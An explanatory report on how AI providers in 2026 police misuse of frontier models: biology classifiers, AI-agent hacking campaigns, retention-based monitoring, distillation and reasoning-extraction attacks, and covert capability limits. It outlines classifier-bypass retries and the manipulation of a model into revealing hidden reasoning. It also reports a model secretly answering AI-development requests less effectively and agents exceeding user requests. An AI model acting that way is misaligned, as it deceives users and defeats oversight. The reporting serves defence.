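Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) ranks requests from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, with dual-use requests, which could serve either purpose, in between. Anthropic blocked the harmful and dual-use requests, along with a neighboring band of very probably harmless requests that it called a "safety margin". Classifiers make mistakes near any boundary, so placing the boundary among harmless requests lets fewer dangerous ones through.

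Anthropic treated biology this way because its tests suggested that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Good and bad projects in biology can also look alike. For example, making a live vaccine means growing the germ it protects against. Anthropic could have held Fable 5 back until it had a better classifier, but that would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

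Anthropic said that under 5% of sessions were affected on average. Heloir Yan, in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, objected that a session can be a single question or an eight-hour job in which an AI agent takes hundreds of steps, any of which might trigger a classifier. If each step had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a 200-step job would have about an 18% chance of at least one (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). The average also hides differences between fields, since a virologist would have seen fallbacks almost every time and an accountant might never see one.

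Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm that tested Fable 5 before its launch, recorded a fallback to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. That doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure, because benchmark tasks differ from ordinary use. Testers who used the API had to decide whether to let Opus answer the blocked questions or mark them as failures, so some of Fable 5's published scores partly reflect its safeguards.

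Over several weeks that summer, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should block, describing harmless uses in more detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then wrote new training data based on the rules and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the version it released in August caused about 85% fewer biology fallbacks. By then, blocked biology requests went to the newer Opus 5.

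The student with the venom question would now probably get an answer from Fable itself, since Anthropic meant the revision to allow health and educational questions. A chemist asking for help designing a new molecule based on the toxin would still get a response from Opus, because Fable still blocked dual-use work in virology, toxicology and molecular design.

Readers can't tell from the 85% figure whether the classifier became more precise or just more lenient, because a classifier that catches less also raises fewer false alarms. Anthropic checked that the new version would "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use research, but didn't give a miss rate in its announcement.

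Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards because the model was better at hacking. It reported that these safeguards still raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, though they were more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. The company had found no evidence of a jailbreak that it would rate as critical.

### Why most flagged requests are innocent

Classifiers have the same trouble with rare attackers as identity checks do, but on a larger scale, because they judge every request. Take a hypothetical provider that receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others:

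- correctly flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- wrongly flagged: 9,999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 50,000

Only about one flag in 527 is correct. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the provider does after a flag. If it sends flagged requests to a weaker model, 50,000 legitimate requests get a somewhat worse answer, which may be worth it to stop 95 dangerous ones. Closing the account after every flag would be intolerable. Having a person review each flag for two minutes would take about 1,670 hours.

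A second check can shorten that queue. If the provider ran the flagged requests through another classifier that was equally accurate, and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, about 90 malicious and 250 honest requests would remain. Real classifiers probably make some of the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

The five malicious requests that got through are a bigger problem than they look because an attacker can keep trying. If each variation of a blocked request has an independent 5% chance of getting past the classifier, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts works is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A system that compares requests can spot 50 similar ones from one account and stop the attacker early, but a classifier that checks each request separately can't detect the connection. A single bypass can also have consequences well beyond one account. In 2026, a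 report of one led to a government order limiting access.

### Misuse that providers have found

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used Claude in a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the attackers. According to the company's account in Fortune (2025), Claude picked out valuable databases, wrote exploit code, collected passwords and did roughly 80–90% of the work. During a ten-day investigation, the company banned accounts as it identified them, notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also developed new classifiers to catch similar attacks.

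*Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act*, by the analyst firm Forrester, describes the campaign as not quite autonomous. But Cybersecurity Dive called it the first time analysts had seen a real attacker automate so much of a multistage attack with an AI agent.

The next year's cases were larger and faster. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. One operation targeted roughly 50 organisations. In it, an AI agent passed tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*).

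CyberScoop reported that in a breach linked to the hacking group ShinyHunters, attackers collected more than 2,100 access tokens for Microsoft's Azure cloud, belonging to more than 40 corporate customers, in about 34 hours. In another case it reported, attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A reviewer who opens an alert the next morning is too late to stop an attack that fast, but may still protect the next victim.

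OpenAI has reported many scams and influence operations, often by people using ChatGPT rather than the API. Between its first public report in February 2024 and October 2025, it disrupted and reported more than 40 networks (OpenAI, 2025). It found that attackers used AI to speed up familiar methods and did not gain new offensive abilities from its models. This is compatible with Anthropic's findings, because an agent can make an attack much faster while using only known techniques.

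OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia. Its operators typed some prompts into ChatGPT by hand and ran an automated chatbot. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes a group of accounts whose users invented personas, some of them Chinese immigrants, to encourage an influencer who was criticising the United States. The users also asked ChatGPT to edit their work reports, which revealed how they tried to avoid detection. A month later, OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) covered a group in Cambodia that ran investment, romance and gambling scams and impersonated the police.

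These cases show that providers catch some attackers, but not what share. Nobody can count undetected operations, and a rise in reported cases could mean more misuse or better detection. Outsiders can't easily check because, as Forrester points out, only the AI companies can see enough of what attackers do with their models. The companies also choose which cases to publish.

The reports suggest that the monitoring has gaps. OpenAI began investigating the Cambodian group after a tip from WhatsApp. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian and a repeat offender, that used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other video models, which OpenAI could not monitor. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages, which leaves each provider with only part of the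 evidence. In both of Anthropic's large hacking cases, the attackers stole credentials before the company stopped them.

Providers could produce stronger evidence by hiring testers to run realistic attacks from ordinary accounts without warning the monitoring team. They could then publish how many attacks the team caught and how long it took to catch them.

### The 30-day rule

By default, OpenAI keeps API prompts and answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Approved businesses can instead get zero data retention, an agreement that the provider does not store their requests and answers. The provider can still run a classifier on each request as it arrives, but it can't compare that request with earlier ones. Anthropic had similar agreements with some business customers.

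On June 9, 2026, Anthropic overrode its zero data retention agreements for its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Covered Models* put them in a new category for which the company would keep prompts and answers for at least 30 days. The rule also applied to customers who bought the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Consumer plans did not change, since Anthropic already kept those conversations. Businesses that wanted to keep zero data retention could stay on older models.

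Anthropic's reason was that some attacks only become visible across many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the examples of spying, data extortion and attackers who send hundreds of variations of a prompt. The company later added stolen credentials as an example. Someone using a bank's stolen API key may send requests that each look ordinary, so that the theft is detectable only as a change from the bank's usual pattern.

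The documented cases support this reasoning, since agents that carry stolen credentials from one session to the next leave evidence in several places, but they don't show that 30 days is the right period. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* noted that Anthropic argued for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time" but never explained why it chose 30 days.

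By default, no Anthropic staff could read the conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers could open one if, for example, an automated system had flagged it. A tamper-proof log recorded each time they did. Anthropic deleted everything else after 30 days unless the law required it to keep the data.

That did not satisfy many banks, hospitals and other regulated businesses. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that they generally understood the security argument but found the models difficult to use under the rule. A company that lets a new supplier store sensitive data has to notify its own customers, change contracts and meet internal rules on storage and audits. Many also work under rules that allow their own cleared employees, but not an Anthropic reviewer, to see privileged legal documents, confidential financial information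 or reports on drug safety.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

OpenAI was the first to offer these customers an alternative. On August 19 it previewed a monitoring system that would preserve zero data retention, whereas Anthropic required data logs (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). Anthropic announced its own solution, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1, after working on the design with more than 100 customers, including several large US banks.

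The system stores prompts and answers in the customer's own cloud account, where the customer can encrypt them with its own keys. In a separate step, automated software examines a rolling window of recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as use of stolen credentials or attempts to develop hacking or biological capabilities. It can also detect an AI agent that goes beyond its user's request, for example by breaking into an internal database.

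When the software finds something, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. The case contains no prompts or answers, so the team has to look up the conversation in its own records. Neither Anthropic's employees nor the cloud company's can read it. Pogorelec explains that for customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's own managed service, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data never leaves its systems.

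*Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that by November 23 businesses could keep prompts and responses on their own servers. The system was still in public beta and did not yet support Microsoft's cloud. For nearly three months before that, Anthropic had let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ordinary zero data retention. The company had argued in June that safety required keeping the data, so it must have judged these customers a low risk or decided that losing their business for the autumn was worse than the risk.

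The customer also takes on work that Anthropic would otherwise do. Help Net Security pointed out that the company's own security team now has to handle the alerts. That could take a lot of staff time if most alerts are false, as in the calculation above. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the company pays its cloud provider for storage. The customer also loses some features. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, customers can't submit new batches of requests for later processing, and using their own encryption key turns off one method of getting answers in a fixed format.

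Alerting the customer makes sense when the customer is the victim, such as when someone steals its credentials or its agent misbehaves. It works less well if the culprit runs the security team or the whole company is a front. Anthropic partly avoids that problem by offering the system only to eligible organisations. It has not disclosed how far back the rolling window reaches, so outsiders can't judge how well the system would detect a slow attack.

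The 30-day retention rule remains the default for Anthropic's strongest models, including Fable 5.2. A small firm that does not qualify for the new system must accept that rule or use an older model.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's counterpart, Private Safety Processing, also looks for patterns across related requests. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the data is kept either in storage that the customer controls or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. In both cases, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account.

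OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice. Under "Private Retention", OpenAI then stores the data in encrypted form, and its staff can't read it unless the law requires them to. Under "Safety Retention", which OpenAI can impose if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, its staff may read requests that classifiers have flagged. Under every arrangement, OpenAI keeps for human review any images that may show child sexual abuse.

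| Arrangement | Who stores the data | Who receives alerts | Who can read flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule, for direct customers | Anthropic | Anthropic | A small group of Anthropic reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | The customer | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer | The customer; OpenAI sees category and severity | The customer's staff |
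| OpenAI Private Retention | OpenAI, encrypted | The customer; OpenAI sees category and severity | The customer's staff; OpenAI's if the law requires it |
| OpenAI Safety Retention | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI's staff |

Because OpenAI gets its own signal, it can act against a customer that ignores alerts or is itself the attacker, but it has to decide without reading the conversation. A wrongly accused customer can appeal, but may have to hand over the private material that the system was supposed to protect.

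Customers also have to trust that the monitoring software does only what the provider claims. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, suggests technical guarantees. These include confidential computing, which uses special hardware to shield data from the machine's operator, and remote attestation, which lets a customer verify which program is running on a distant computer. Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved problems, because a provider has to keep changing its monitoring as attackers adapt, and each change replaces the program that the customer verified.

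## How do providers stop customers from copying their models?

Customers can't download a model's weights through an API, but some try to copy the model by collecting millions of its answers and training another model on them. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each reported large attempts to do this, and their countermeasures also affect honest developers. Anthropic also tried to stop competitors from using Claude to build their own models, and apologised a day later for doing so in secret.

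### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. As Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) explains, a developer often sends the teacher problems in one field and uses the answers for supervised fine-tuning of the student. The student can have a different design and far fewer weights than the teacher, and it mostly learns the skills that the collected answers demonstrate.

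Without a teacher model, good training examples are expensive because skilled people have to write them. In June 2026 Anthropic charged about $25 per million output tokens for its Opus models, going by prices in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a post by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert in the newsletter Interconnects. At that price, a 1,000-token solution to a programming problem cost 2.5 cents, plus a little for the question. A developer can also use the teacher model to write the problems or to grade answers in reinforcement fine-tuning.

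An API that returns token probabilities gives away more with each request. Suppose a teacher gives the next word a 60% chance of being "food", 30% "water" and 10% "milk". A text answer contains only one of these words, and supervised fine-tuning treats that word as the right one. A developer who can see the probabilities can instead train the student to minimise

−Σ p(v) log q(v),

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for each possible token v, and q(v) is the student's. The sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. Someone who saw only the text would have to repeat the prompt about 900 times to estimate the 10% to within roughly one percentage point (0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.01² = 900).

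Limiting the token probabilities an API returns, as OpenAI does, makes distillation less efficient. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that API outputs could reveal the whole final layer of two OpenAI production models. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

### Permitted and forbidden distillation

AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, and Google's cloud business offers distillation to its customers. But Google's terms forbid anyone to distil Gemini without permission, and Anthropic's forbid customers to use Claude to develop any competing model.

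These bans are broad but hard to enforce. Lawyers could argue over whether a shop competes with Anthropic if it uses Claude's answers to train a small model that sorts the shop's own email. A provider also has to notice a breach before it can close the account or sue. Most of the companies accused in 2026 are in China, where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude, so if the accusations are true, they also broke Anthropic's location rules.

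### The accusations of 2026

On February 12, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce its abilities in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning. It did not say who was responsible, but attributed such attempts in general to researchers and private companies around the world.

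The same day, OpenAI accused DeepSeek in a memo to a US House committee of collecting outputs from American models. According to the memo, as quoted by The News, DeepSeek employees had written code to do this, and accounts associated with them used third-party services that hid where their requests came from. Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI had been raising the issue privately since shortly after DeepSeek released its R1 model.

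Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it identified the companies from internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same behaviour. It said it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. It also said MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Many honest customers also switch quickly to a new model, so the match Anthropic found between the traffic and MiniMax's public product plans is better evidence.

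In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of running the largest campaign it had yet found. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that the campaign involved 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) collected the higher counts that Anthropic published in September. The counts cover different periods, so the table's last column gives a daily average.

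| Accused developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

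Anthropic also disclosed in that September report that only one of its misuse cases, a distillation case, involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model.

On September 30, OpenAI accused people working for Moonshot of running the core of a campaign to extract hidden reasoning from its models. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, and had counted 15,000 suspicious users by July 28, when it shut the campaign down. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says the operators manipulated the model into reproducing reasoning it was supposed to keep hidden, without breaking the company's encryption or reaching stored conversations. OpenAI has since fixed the bug that allowed this.

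OpenAI published no technical evidence that Moonshot was involved. Anthropic described its evidence but didn't release data that an outsider could check. Lambert thought Anthropic was within its rights to complain, but found its claims not transparent enough to be fully believable.

Even if every attribution is right, the number of exchanges doesn't show how much a student model learned from them. For example, Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on July 16, so the prompts OpenAI saw at the peak of the campaign came too late to help train it.

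### What the accused say

The companies have said little. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo, and Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop in July. Alibaba had not responded to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

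China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the American accusations about Kimi K3 by denying that Chinese companies had distilled American models and arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the response as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that in September the ministry called the accusations groundless and accused the United States of a double standard. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a normal technique, but it objects to the fake accounts and the breach of its terms, which the ministry's argument about common practice doesn't address.

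Critics in the United States have made a different charge of hypocrisy. Futurism pointed out that Anthropic trained its own models on copyrighted material from the web, and Fortune (2026) discussed the February accusations alongside the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. This weakens Anthropic's moral complaint but has no bearing on whether the accused companies did what Anthropic says.

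### Government and industry responses

In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, issued a memo on industrial-scale distillation. According to ASIS International, he warned that foreign developers could sell models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost and deliberately remove safety protections. American law offered few remedies. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that existing export controls did not cover unauthorized distillation.

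After Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House accused the company of distilling American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction developers of Chinese models that contained stolen intellectual property within weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation* reported less alarm in the industry. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not confirm the accusation, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, urged the government to let American firms use Chinese open models.

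In a joint advisory in September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu) of making distillation the core of their work, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The advisory contains some careless mistakes. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek collected data from Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025. They also listed gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI lets anyone download it. These mistakes don't clear the companies, but they are a reason not to treat the advisory as independent proof of what Anthropic and OpenAI had already alleged.

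The agencies recommended that American companies share information to recognise campaigns that use several providers at once. OpenAI has shared what it learned from the July campaign with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and said that other companies' models had the same weakness. Anthropic passes technical indicators to other developers and cloud companies. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubted that the United States could stop such copying.

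### Hiding the reasoning

Distillers most want the reasoning a model writes before its answer, because it shows the student model how to reach a solution. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that in a test by Anthropic, a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well models fix real software bugs. A student trained on summarised reasoning scored 71.8%.

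Summaries therefore make distillation less effective but don't prevent it. The size of the effect depends on how good the student model was to begin with. If it had started at 60%, the full reasoning would have added 20.4 points and the summaries 11.8, so a distiller would still get more than half of the benefit. Honest developers who want to know why Claude made a mistake also see only the summary.

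Summaries also give attackers a reason to try to extract the original text, as they did with Gemini and OpenAI's models. Lambert suspected that providers could not fully prevent this without making their models less intelligent.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated from early evidence that new defences had cut the data harvested by distillers by 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quoted the company's figure that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens.

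With Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, API accounts created after August 31, 2026 can't edit earlier parts of a conversation before sending it back, which makes it harder to try repeatedly to extract the hidden reasoning. Classifiers also look for extraction attempts and block them. 许 reported that they wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests. Accounts that keep trying get lower usage limits, and since September 24 they have again had to pay for blocked requests.

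Anthropic's results suggest that Lambert was too pessimistic, but the company can only count the extraction it detects, so a new method that went unnoticed would make its defences look more effective than they are. Anthropic also acknowledges that attackers can move to another company's less protected model.

Some developers had to rewrite their software because of the editing rule, and classifiers can block honest customers by mistake. Anthropic said it had also given up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. At June 2026 Opus prices, each trillion tokens would have brought in $5 million to $25 million, depending on the mix of input and output.

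### Spotting a collection campaign

Classifiers that evaluate one request at a time can miss distillation because the requests are often ordinary. Anthropic gave the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, and thousands of customers might write something similar.

Counting requests per account does little to detect copying. Alibaba's alleged 28.8 million exchanges, spread over 25,000 accounts and 45 days, come to about 26 a day for each account, which a busy programmer could match. Anthropic therefore looks for groups of accounts that send similar prompts, share payment methods and coordinate their timing. Large volumes of repetitive requests about one valuable skill, such as coding, are another sign of copying.

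Distillers try to break up these patterns by buying access from resellers. Anthropic found one reseller managing more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The reseller mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic bans one account, another replaces it. The company has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some within two hours of their first attempt.

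The US agencies suggested watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, though a start-up's account would look the same on the day it launches its product.

They also recommended that companies "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. Google says it already has defences that can make a student model perform worse. An attacker who gets an error message knows to try something else, while one who gets slightly worse answers may not notice. An honest customer flagged by mistake wouldn't notice either. If a developer sent a million requests and the provider wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, 1,000 answers would be worse, and the developer couldn't tell which.

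### Fable 5's hidden limits

A ban on building competing models also covers people who never train on Claude's answers, such as an engineer at another AI company who asks Claude to help design a training system. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it began to enforce this part of the ban through the model.

Anthropic disclosed the change in a 319-page system card, which describes a model's abilities and safety tests. If Fable detected a request about frontier model development, such as building infrastructure for large training runs or designing AI chips, it would still answer, but less effectively. Anthropic could do this by rewriting the customer's prompt, altering the model's activations or applying a small fine-tuned correction to its weights. Requests about hacking or biology caused a visible switch to Opus 4.8, but the limits on frontier model development would "not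 be visible to the user".

Anthropic estimated that the covert limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Most of that traffic would presumably come from people who build AI models for a living. Anthropic's separate estimate of under 5% of sessions was for the visible switches.

Researchers objected within hours. Lambert wrote that a model that becomes less intelligent without notice to the user is "categorically misaligned", and that he could no longer trust the best available model in his field. The research firm SemiAnalysis said the filters were already affecting its programming work. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, worried for scientists who build AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that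 AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly.

Secrecy also undermined safety research. Someone measuring how well Fable could speed up AI development, the ability that worried Anthropic, could have unknowingly tested a weakened model and underestimated the danger.

On June 10, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible. In its explanation, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company said it had hidden them partly to release Fable quickly. Customers can probe a visible safeguard to find out what triggers it, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard could also target fewer requests and raise fewer false alarms. Flagged requests would now switch to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and API customers would receive a reason. Anthropic warned that this might cause more false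 alarms, so the 0.03% estimate doesn't apply to the visible version.

Lambert praised the quick change but said it did not fully restore trust. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

### Safety or a commercial lead?

Anthropic argued that its recent models can speed up AI development, and that selling this help to everyone could lead other companies to build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. It had described this concern in a risk report in February, four months before Fable's release, so the argument predates the new limits. It also said it was unsure how severe the risk was.

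The restriction was poorly suited to reducing that risk. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research. The leading company would advance as fast as before while its competitors slowed down. A longer lead could make the world safer if Anthropic used the extra time for safety work, but the policy did not commit it to that.

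The limits probably didn't slow the strongest competitors much either. OpenAI and Google have capable models of their own, and anyone Anthropic blocks still gets help from Opus 4.8. Academics and small companies have fewer alternatives, and they are the least likely to build the next frontier model.

None of this shows that Anthropic acted for commercial reasons, although it had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the release. A company that sincerely wanted to slow its rivals for safety reasons would adopt much the same rule as one protecting its lead. The safety argument would be more convincing if Anthropic had a vetted programme for AI researchers, like those for security and biology, especially if it admitted people who compete with Anthropic.

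## Which frontier models can customers fine-tune?

Customers cannot fine-tune the newest models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic through a public service. They can still fine-tune some older or smaller models from OpenAI and Google, Amazon's own models, and many open-weight models. OpenAI, which runs the best-known service, will stop accepting new training jobs on January 6, 2027. Anthropic no longer offers fine-tuning for any Claude model.

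The table is current as of early December 2026. Microsoft Foundry, Google Cloud and Amazon's Bedrock and SageMaker AI are cloud services that run models for businesses, including other developers' models. Tinker, from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, is a service for fine-tuning open-weight models.

| Provider | Newest tunable model | Type of fine-tuning | Who may use it | Can the customer take the weights? |
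|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Supervised and preference | Existing customers still using a tuned model, until January 6, 2027 | No |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-5 | Reinforcement | Customers Microsoft approves | No |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.8 Flash; Gemini 3.5 Flash for reinforcement | Supervised; reinforcement in preview | Google Cloud customers | No |
| Anthropic | None | None | Nobody | No |
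| Amazon | Nova 2 Lite on Bedrock; other Nova 2 models on SageMaker AI | Supervised and reinforcement | AWS customers; deeper training needs approval | No |
| SageMaker AI, open-weight models | gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3 and others | Supervised, preference and reinforcement | AWS customers | The tuned model stays in the customer's AWS account |
| Tinker | Open-weight models, including Qwen | Supervised and reinforcement, using LoRA | Anyone who signs up | Yes |

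### OpenAI's service, from GPT-3 to o4-mini

OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-3 to all its API developers in December 2021. GPT-3 was poor at following instructions, so training it on examples was often the easiest way to get consistent answers. Customers could fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo from August 2023, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from the summer of 2024.

Until December 2024, customers fine-tuning OpenAI's models had to supply the right answers themselves. That month OpenAI added preference fine-tuning and began testing reinforcement fine-tuning with selected organisations. It opened GPT-4.1 to fine-tuning in April 2025, and in May it made reinforcement fine-tuning more widely available, for the reasoning model o4-mini.

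After that, the models customers could fine-tune fell behind OpenAI's newest ones. The company released GPT-5 in August 2025 but let only a limited group fine-tune it. In May 2026, a developer pointed out in the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that supervised fine-tuning was limited to the GPT-4.1 family and reinforcement fine-tuning to o4-mini. OpenAI had released both in April 2025, so anyone starting a fine-tuning project had to use a model more than a year old.

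### The closure

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in three steps. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. From July 2, it also stopped accepting them from organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. An accounting firm that ran its tuned model only during the spring tax season, for example, could have lost the right to retrain it for the following year. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027.

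Existing tuned models will keep working until OpenAI shuts down the models they are based on. Many customers will lose their tuned models on January 14, when OpenAI shuts down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day will be able to use the result for about a week.

OpenAI announced those four shutdowns on October 14, giving three months' notice instead of the six months it normally promises in its policy. A developer in the forum thread had expected six months for GPT-4.1. OpenAI doesn't explain the shorter period in its notice. It recommends replacing all four models with GPT-6 Luna, but self-serve customers won't be able to fine-tune that model either by the time the old ones shut down. Some developers may be able to keep using an old model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity through OpenAI's sales team.

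OpenAI has probably already shut down o4-mini, the reasoning model that customers could fine-tune. According to the forum thread in May, o4-mini had a shutdown date later in 2026, and it no longer appears in OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns.

### Why OpenAI closed it

OpenAI's notice gives dates for the closure but no reason. Two passages from the company's email, which a customer posted in another thread, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, don't give a reason either. Developers have offered their own explanations.

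One possible explanation is that tuning has become less necessary. A developer in the first thread suggested that models from GPT-5.5 onwards might follow instructions well enough for customers to share the same few models. This is plausible for customers who only wanted a fixed format or a certain tone, but less so for specialist work that instructions can't fully describe.

Others suspected that the reason was cost. One developer thought fine-tuning might return once Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, had spare computing power, and the customer who posted the email guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money. Fine-tuned models do cost a provider more to support than one would expect from their traffic, because the provider has to adapt its training system to each new base model and keep many private versions ready to answer requests, however rarely customers use them.

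Demand may also have been low. Microsoft wrote in February 2026 that "hundreds of customers" had used tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on its platform. That is a small number for two popular models, though those customers had processed trillions of tokens. OpenAI's notice contains no usage figures for its own service. In June OpenAI also announced that it would discontinue Agent Builder and its Evals dashboard for testing models, so fine-tuning may have been one of several developer tools it no longer wanted to maintain.

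OpenAI may also have acted for safety reasons, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. Closing the service removes that risk from its platform, whatever the motive. But OpenAI didn't mention safety in its notice, and it let active customers continue training for eight months, which would be strange if it considered the danger urgent. Shutting out new customers first fits a safety motive, since OpenAI knew least about them, but companies normally wind down products this way too.

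### OpenAI models on Microsoft Foundry

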